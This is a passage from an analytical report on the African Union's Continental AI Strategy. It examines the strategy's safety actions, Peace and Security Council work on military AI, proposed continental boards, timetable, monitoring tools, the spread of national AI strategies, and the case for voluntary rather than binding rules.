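- In the physical world, they point to generative AI inside critical infrastructure and military systems.

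The strategy takes its groups of threats from a UK government paper on the risks of generative AI up to 2025. It runs from 2025 to 2030, so the list covers a period that was ending when the work began. It also asks for continuous assessment of new risks, which would bring the list up to date if someone carried it out.

The strategy also describes a military danger in which an AI system wrongly predicts an attack and the government relying on it moves troops to the border. The neighbouring country treats the troops as a threat and mobilises too, which seems to confirm the prediction. The strategy names autonomous weapons as another risk, but only in half a sentence.

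The strategy mentions existential risks once, where it says the AU Commission is to lead Africa's participation in global debates on AI governance and the "future planetary and existential risks of AI". It doesn't explain what these risks are or what position Africa should take on them.

A search of the text finds nothing on losing control of an AI system. The phrase "human control" occurs once, in a summary of the 2021 resolution by the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights. The strategy sets no tests for dangerous capabilities, such as whether a model could help someone build a weapon, and no thresholds above which an advanced model would face extra checks. The nearest provision is a proposed ethics board to review "novel, large-scale" systems, but the strategy gives no figure for "large-scale". It also asks member states to develop rules for "advanced and complex AI Systems",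 and governments could use those rules to add tests and thresholds later.

Computing is scarce in Africa, so such thresholds could apply to few developers there. However, African governments and companies use models trained elsewhere. Buyers could ask suppliers for the results of their dangerous-capability tests, but the strategy does not suggest this.

Action area 11 promises "technical standards to ensure the safety and security of AI systems across the Continent". A usable standard would state what to test, how to test it and what result counts as a pass. The five actions in the safety chapter are an expert group, awareness-raising and training, a centre of excellence, a review of national cybersecurity, and an annual conference. None of them names a standard or a body to write one. The governance chapter has a general action to "put in place practical tools and standards", but it doesn't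 name anyone to write them either. A government could therefore complete every action in the safety chapter and still have no technical standard to apply.

### Which safety tasks exist

An outsider can check three of the five actions, because they would produce a group, an institution and an event.

| Task | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Expert group on AI, peace and security | Exists, and first met in March 2025 |
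| Centre of excellence on AI safety and security | No public sign that the AU has designated one |
| Annual conference on AI safety and security | No public sign that the AU Commission has held one |

The expert group stems at least as much from the AU's Peace and Security Council, which deals with conflicts, as from the strategy. The Council's *Communiqué PSC/PR/COMM.1214 (2024)* (2024), dated 13 June, asked the Commission for an advisory group on AI, peace, security and governance, five weeks before ministers endorsed the strategy. Amani Africa's *Artificial Intelligence and its impact on peace, security and governance* (2025) treats the advisory group and the strategy's expert group as the same body, which seems sensible because their tasks overlap closely.

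The AU Advisory Group on AI held its first meeting on 6 March 2025, with experts from Africa's five regions and representatives of AU departments, the UN and a network of think tanks. According to *AU Advisory Group on AI*, a page in the AU's document repository, the group has a renewable four-year term, reports every six months and advises on subjects from cybersecurity to the ethics of military AI.

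The centre of excellence has made less progress. Under the strategy's timetable, such centres are to be designated in 2025 and 2026. In the African Union Peace and Security Council's *Communiqué PSC/MIN/COMM.1339 (2026)* (2026), dated 16 April, ministers directed the Commission only to "explore" an African centre of excellence on AI. It would cover AI in general, including peace and security.

Two events come close to the promised conference. AU-PIDA reported that in 2025 the AU Commission, Ethiopia's government and the Institute for Security Studies held a policy dialogue in Addis Ababa with participants from more than 40 African countries. It dealt with developing and regulating AI broadly, so it better fits the Executive Council's request for an African AI conference in 2025. The UN Economic Commission for Africa's *Cybersecurity in the age of AI* (2026) describes a two-day conference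 in the same city that June, on a subject closer to that of the promised conference. The UN commission and an Ethiopian cybersecurity association convened it, although the strategy gives the task to the AU Commission.

### Military AI and the Peace and Security Council

The African Union's Peace and Security Council has done more on AI and conflict than the strategy asked for, though most of this has been requesting documents. In June 2024 it asked for a comprehensive study "as soon as possible" and a Common African Position on AI, peace, security, democracy and development. Twenty-two months later, the Council was still asking the Commission to speed up both, though it welcomed progress on a shorter policy brief.

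Dersso and Habu see the April 2026 session as the start of a shift from optimism to realism. In 2024, members had wanted AI in "all peace processes". In 2026, ministers stressed African control of the technology and backed rules in line with humanitarian law and "meaningful human control", the idea that a person must keep real authority over what a system does. Their position goes further than the strategy, though they didn't define "meaningful".

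The 2024 requests were more specific, however, about the conduct of war. They included a common position on how humanitarian law governs AI in armed conflict, and frameworks for AI in military operations. The 2026 communiqué doesn't repeat the request for a common position, and supports only the "progressive development" of governance frameworks. Dersso and Habu themselves want more attention to autonomous weapons, drone warfare and targeting by algorithm.

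African conflicts already involve drones with some autonomy. Tombe and Kilungu cite a UN panel's report on the use of an autonomous drone in Libya in 2020. Semi-autonomous drones are more common. Ethiopia used the Turkish Bayraktar TB2 in Tigray, and Mali used it around Kidal. In Sudan, both sides use drones against each other and against civilians. Tombe and Kilungu argue that African policymakers discuss autonomous weapons largely in private, and they want the AU to take part in UN talks on them.

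The Peace and Security Council also wants predictive AI in the AU's Continental Early Warning System, which monitors signs of conflict. Better forecasts could give mediators more time, but a false alarm issued with the AU's authority could start the spiral of mobilisation that the Continental AI Strategy warns about. Ministers asked for "due consideration to ethical governance and capacity constraints", but didn't specify how accurate a forecast must be or who checks it before it goes out.

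In March 2026 the African Union Peace and Security Council held a session on women and technology-facilitated violence. Its *Communiqué PSC/PR/COMM.1334 (2026)* (2026) calls for the early warning system to track AI-related threats to women, whether from states or other groups. allAfrica (2026) reported that AI governance was also one of four priorities when the Council met its European Union counterpart on 5 November.

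### Should the strategy have gone into more detail?

Enwereazu mainly objects that the strategy lacks detailed counterterrorism measures and practical guidelines for using AI in national and regional security operations. Armed groups in Africa already use AI for propaganda and video editing. This use is still limited and experimental, but the tools are easy to get. Many states lack the money and expertise to develop defences alone. Because the strategy is voluntary, Enwereazu expects its implementation to vary with each government's political will.

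There are decent reasons for leaving such detail to later documents. The ministers who first approved the strategy were responsible for communication and information technology, not armies or counterterrorism units. Publishing defensive measures in full could help the people they are meant to stop. Technical advice also goes out of date quickly, as the UK list of threats did, and countries with strong cybersecurity agencies need different guidance from countries with none. The expert group and the centre of excellence could supply and update that guidance.

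This defence only works if the later documents appear, and so far the most important ones are late. ENA's *Ethiopia Leads AU Push to Harness AI for Peace* reports that Ethiopia's foreign minister, Gedion Timothewos, who chaired the April 2026 session, raised the possible misuse of AI by terrorist and criminal networks. The session's communiqué does not mention terrorism.

Enwereazu's point about practical guidelines is therefore stronger than the one about counterterrorism. The basic advice includes who may log in to a government AI system, how soon an operator must report a breach, and what to check before connecting a model to a power grid. Much of it is not secret and would not go out of date quickly, so a short annex could have covered it in 2024.

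## Who is to govern AI, and by when

The Continental AI Strategy leaves most AI governance to the member states. The AU would supply advice and model laws, and represent the members' common position abroad.

### The steps for a government

The plan for each government has five parts. As an example, take a ride-hailing company whose software cuts off drivers with low ratings.

1. Apply existing laws and amend them where necessary. The strategy lists nine kinds, including data protection, consumer protection and competition law. A data protection law might let a driver see the records behind the decision.
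2. Find the gaps. Labour law may not protect drivers who aren't employees, and the strategy itself names gig and platform workers as a possible gap.
3. Write a national AI strategy after open public consultation, in which drivers and companies could both argue for the rules they want.
4. Set up impact assessments and independent oversight. An institution outside the company and the ministry would enforce standards, hear the driver's complaint and provide a remedy.
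5. Keep researching. Researchers would check whether the rules had worked, and the government would revise them.

The strategy doesn't set a strict order between applying existing laws, which it calls "a crucial first step", and writing national strategies, which it calls "important starting points". Beginning with existing laws makes sense because people can already use them, while a national strategy gives nobody legal rights.

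Later work supports this choice. The OECD's *AI governance in Africa*, which draws on a March 2026 workshop with officials from 12 African countries, concludes that most countries already have laws they can build on. Sidney's *Africa Is Writing AI Rules Faster Than the World Notices* (2026) goes further, arguing that rules on data, profiling and procurement already regulate AI in much of Africa, even where nobody calls them AI rules.

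The OECD is more doubtful about new institutions. It suggests that where regulators lack staff and expertise, enforcing existing laws better may achieve more. A small state could follow both pieces of advice by giving oversight to its data protection authority, provided the authority is independent of the ministries whose systems it would check.

The AU's most useful help may be the model AI laws that the strategy promises, which states could adapt to their own needs. The strategy also proposes regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test products under supervision and relaxed or adapted rules.

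### Three continental bodies

The African Union's strategy proposes two boards and a coordination mechanism.

| Body | Task | Members | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory Board on AI | Research on governance and on AI's social and economic effects; technical help and training for policymakers | Not specified | 2025–2026 |
| AI Ethics Board | Review of applications to develop "novel, large-scale AI systems" | Not specified, but the board is to be independent | None |
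| High-level coordination mechanism | Joint action and stronger African participation in global AI debates | Member states, regional economic communities and AU organs, with the Commission in charge | None |

The coordination mechanism is meant to help African officials take part in global meetings on AI. Most of these meetings take place in rich countries, where travel is expensive, and officials may not hear about them in time or have the technical knowledge to follow them. The strategy proposes a portal listing major events, training for diplomats, bids to host meetings in Africa, and workshops to agree on common positions beforehand. These are among its cheapest actions, and an outsider could easily check whether most of them have been carried out.

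African countries would cooperate through forums, an online platform for sharing knowledge, and AU summits with AI on the agenda. A government writing its first strategy could learn from Egypt, which updated its own in 2025. The AU also needs to organize its own work on AI better, since Turobov found overlapping drafts and fragmented coordination.

### An application to the Ethics Board

Suppose a university laboratory in Dakar wants to use thousands of hours of recorded calls to train a speech model for health hotlines across West Africa. The strategy's one sentence on the Ethics Board leaves four questions open.

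The laboratory would first have to work out whether its model counts as "novel" and "large-scale". The sentence has no threshold for computing power, data or number of users. If the laboratory adapted an existing model, it could argue that the result wasn't novel.

The Board "reviews applications", but the strategy does not require anyone to submit one. Careless laboratories might not apply, so the Board would tend to see the projects that least need review.

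If the Board found that callers hadn't agreed to the use of their recordings, it could object. But the strategy doesn't give the Board the power to refuse approval, so the laboratory could go ahead anyway. If the AU later added that power, it would also need to create an appeal procedure, because a wrong refusal could end a useful project.

The Board's scope may also be too narrow. It would review "research groups" that want to develop systems, a term that may or may not include companies. It would not clearly cover a foreign firm that trains a model elsewhere and sells it in Senegal. Since Africans mostly use models from abroad, the Board could review local laboratories but miss most of the systems that affect people.

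The AU could fix some of this without a treaty. Governments and funders could make the Board's approval a condition for research grants or for time on a shared regional computer. Medical ethics committees get much of their influence this way, because researchers need their approval to get funding and publish results. Foreign products would need a different check, such as a condition in public procurement.

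### The timetable

| Years | Stage | Main work |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Preparation | Preparatory activities, not specified |
| 2025–2026 | Phase 1 | Governance frameworks, national strategies, fundraising, training, the Advisory Board and centres of excellence |
| 2027 | Midterm review | Refining the indicators and improving implementation |
| From 2028 | Phase 2 | "Core projects and actions" |

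Phase 1 ends in 2026 and Phase 2 begins in 2028, not in 2027 as some accounts have it. The African Union reserves 2027 for the review. The timetable contains little else for that year, but it includes no instruction for governments to stop work.

The strategy describes its period as five years "between 2025 and 2030", although that makes six calendar years if both 2025 and 2030 are counted. Phase 2 would then last three years at most, and the timetable doesn't list the core projects that have to fit into that time. The Advisory Board and the centres of excellence are due by the end of December 2026, but the Ethics Board has no due date.

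### How the AU would measure progress

The Continental AI Strategy promises three main monitoring tools:

- An African AI readiness index would track member states' progress in the priority areas of their national AI strategies.
- A public dashboard would show progress in spreading AI's benefits, reducing its risks and building skills and research.
- Member states would evaluate their own national strategies, with information on budgets, funding and specific targets.

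If the index measures each country against its own national strategy, it can't score a country that has none. It could also reward modest plans, since a government that promised two training courses and held both would score higher than one that promised a data centre and finished half of it. A few indicators common to all 55 states would help with both problems.

National reports could be the most informative of the three, because they would cover money and targets. But governments would be assessing themselves, and the strategy sets no penalty for a late or flattering report. The AU also wants regional AI observatories to collect data "based on targets of the continental AI strategy", but the strategy contains few numerical targets.

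The African Union's *Draft Continental AI Strategy* (2024) listed a "Summary of Actions and Outcomes" in its table of contents, but the final text has no such summary. A list pairing each action with an expected result would have given the 2027 review something to measure against. Reviewers will now have to take the expected results from the Commission's implementation plan, if they can obtain it.

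### What exists at the end of Phase 1

The strategy asks the Commission for a five-year implementation plan that takes account of the differences between member states. In a press release carried by Future Media News (2025) in April 2025, the AU said it was already supporting governments through "its five-year Implementation Plan". But there is no public sign of the plan. In June 2026, the OECD's online list *AI initiatives from African Union* included the strategy but no plan. The Commission may well have an internal version, but outsiders can't use it to check progress, and a ministry can't easily align its budget with it.

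There is also no public sign of the Advisory Board or the Ethics Board. The Commission may still have started on them, since preparatory work on a board often isn't public. The coordination mechanism is even harder to check, because it could just be a regular meeting of existing officials.

Several other bodies and documents have confusingly similar names:

- The AU Advisory Group on AI is the expert group on peace and security, not the general Advisory Board.
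- The Africa AI Council of November 2025 belongs to Smart Africa, an alliance separate from the AU that contributed to the strategy.
- The Africa Public Interest AI Council will also advise governments on AI rules, according to Njaaga, in *Who gets a say as Africa races to write AI rules?*. It isn't one of the bodies that the strategy proposes.
- AUDA-NEPAD's *AI Roadmap for Africa* covers 2025 to 2030, the same years as the strategy, and comes from the AU's development agency. It is a separate document from the plan that the strategy requests from the Commission.
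- The African AI Policy Tracker covers every AU member state and uses 80 indicators, but it belongs to a foundation, as Graphic Online's *New AI governance platform seeks to map Africa’s digital future* explains. It could be a useful substitute until the AU has its own dashboard.

The AU has also given AI a political sponsor, Ethiopian prime minister Abiy Ahmed. The African Union's *Champion Presidents* lists him as Champion for Artificial Intelligence and Digital Health, confirming earlier news reports. Yaregal (2026), in *Abiy Named AU Champion for AI and Digital Health*, reported the appointment on 9 March, after the AU's February summit, and ENA's *PM Abiy Appointed AU Champion for AI and Digital Health* (2026) announced it on 23 April.

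A champion lobbies other leaders and reports on progress at AU summits. Horn Review's *Artificial Intelligence, Data Sovereignty and the African Union* (2026), an opinion piece, objects that this cannot replace an institution that monitors states, requires reports from them and settles disputes. The objection is fair, but a champion can still be useful. The African Union credits Mahamadou Issoufou, then president of Niger, with visiting member states to collect the ratifications that the African free trade area needed. Abiy could do the same for the AU's data protection treaty.

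### Six national strategies, then seventeen

In July 2024 the African Union counted six countries with a stand-alone AI strategy: Algeria, Benin, Egypt, Mauritius, Rwanda and Senegal. The OECD's table for April 2026 lists 17, or 31% of the AU's members. CIPIT (2026), a Kenyan research centre on technology law, counted "at least thirteen" in July 2026. Its list leaves out Côte d'Ivoire, Libya, Mauritania and Zimbabwe, which the OECD includes.

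The rise from six to 17 overstates what has happened since the AU acted. The OECD dates first strategies in Tunisia, Ghana and Zimbabwe to 2022 or 2023, but the AU didn't count them. Without those three, eight countries are new:

- Ethiopia, Mauritania and Zambia adopted strategies in 2024, possibly before July.
- Côte d'Ivoire, Kenya, Lesotho, Libya and Nigeria adopted theirs in 2025.

By the OECD's dates, between five and eight countries have adopted a first AI strategy since the continental one. The dates are also uncertain, because the AU and the OECD give different years for Algeria, Egypt and Rwanda, three of the original six.

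It is also hard to know how much credit the AU deserves. The strategy's annex said in 2024 that Ethiopia, Kenya, Mauritania and Nigeria were already taking "significant steps" towards AI policies, so half of the eight had started without the strategy. Rwanda published its policy in 2023, so it can't have been responding to the AU's text, although *Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda publish national AI plans* (Williams, 2026) presents all three countries' plans as continental guidance turned into national action.

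Some national plans are easier to check than the continental one. Williams reports that Kenya's documents include a target of more than 100,000 kilometres of optical fibre by 2027. But CIPIT finds that the national strategies as a group are rather aspirational, broad and generally non-binding.

Work continued in the last months of Phase 1:

- The East African Community had a draft regional strategy before its ministers in November, as Whitehead (2026), in *East African Community Moves Towards Regional AI Strategy*, reported.
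- Zimbabwe's cabinet approved an ethics charter to guide its 2026–2030 strategy, according to Whitehead (2026), in *Zimbabwe’s Cabinet Approves National AI Charter*.
- Gabon was moving to finalise its strategy at the end of November, after officials and development partners had reviewed the draft, according to Whitehead (2026), in *Gabon Moves to Finalise National AI Strategy for 2026–2030*.

South Africa's government withdrew a draft AI policy in April 2026 after AI-generated academic and legal references were found in it. The country is therefore missing from the World Bank's map of economies with a national AI strategy (Whitehead, 2026, *South Africa Left Off World Bank's Global AI Strategy Map*). Yet the AU counted more organisations working on AI in South Africa than in any other African country. The number of national strategies is a poor measure of where people build or use AI.

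Phase 1 was supposed to concentrate on national strategies, among other things. It will almost certainly end with most member states still without one.

### Would a binding text have done better?

The strategy is voluntary, so governments can ignore it, and results have so far varied between countries, as Enwereazu expected. *Artificial intelligence and data governance in Africa*, a November 2026 paper by Okolo, Abiero and Musoni, also finds that progress on AI strategies and data protection is uneven.

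The Malabo Convention shows how slow a treaty might have been. The AU adopted it in 2014, and it came into force only in June 2023. Akana and King'ori counted 15 ratifications after a decade. At that pace, the other 40 states would need roughly another 27 years to ratify it.

This record is a reason for caution about binding texts as well as voluntary ones. If the AU had adopted an AI treaty in 2024 and it had taken as long as the Malabo Convention to enter into force, it would have done so in 2033, three years after the strategy ends. It would also have bound only the states that ratified it, so the results would still have been uneven.

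Countries have also passed data protection laws without waiting for the treaty. The Continental AI Strategy notes that the number of African countries with such a law more than doubled in a decade. A government doesn't need its neighbours' agreement to protect its own citizens' data or to write a national AI strategy, so voluntary guidance can work reasonably well for both. It works less well where states depend on each other. A country that sends health records to a regional data pool needs assurance that the others will protect them, and voluntary guidance gives little because any state can stop following it.

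The strongest argument for a voluntary text is its usefulness in global negotiations. Spiniello starts from the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which met in Geneva in July 2026, and from Anu Bradford's account of three "digital empires", the United States, China and the European Union. In her account, other countries mainly receive rules, platforms and infrastructure made elsewhere. Spiniello sees the AU's strategy, together with the Malabo Convention and other AU texts, as an example of how states can set shared priorities and coordinate before negotiations reach their final stages. Delegations can do this without 55 parliaments passing a law, and a small country has a better chance of getting a clause changed as part of a bloc than alone.

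But even common positions take time, as the Peace and Security Council's long wait for one on AI shows. They also need some means of enforcement. Sidney warns of "governance without power" and argues that rules bind large technology companies when states control something those companies want, such as access to a market or a government contract. He expects more from shared procurement standards and collective bargaining than from any single institution. Tombe and Kilungu add that global commitments need national strategies or other accountability mechanisms, backed by strong state institutions.

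The two kinds of work therefore depend on each other. An African delegation that asks foreign companies to accept independent audits will be more convincing if several member states already require them. A shared procurement clause would let those states start requiring audits before the Ethics Board or a new treaty exists.
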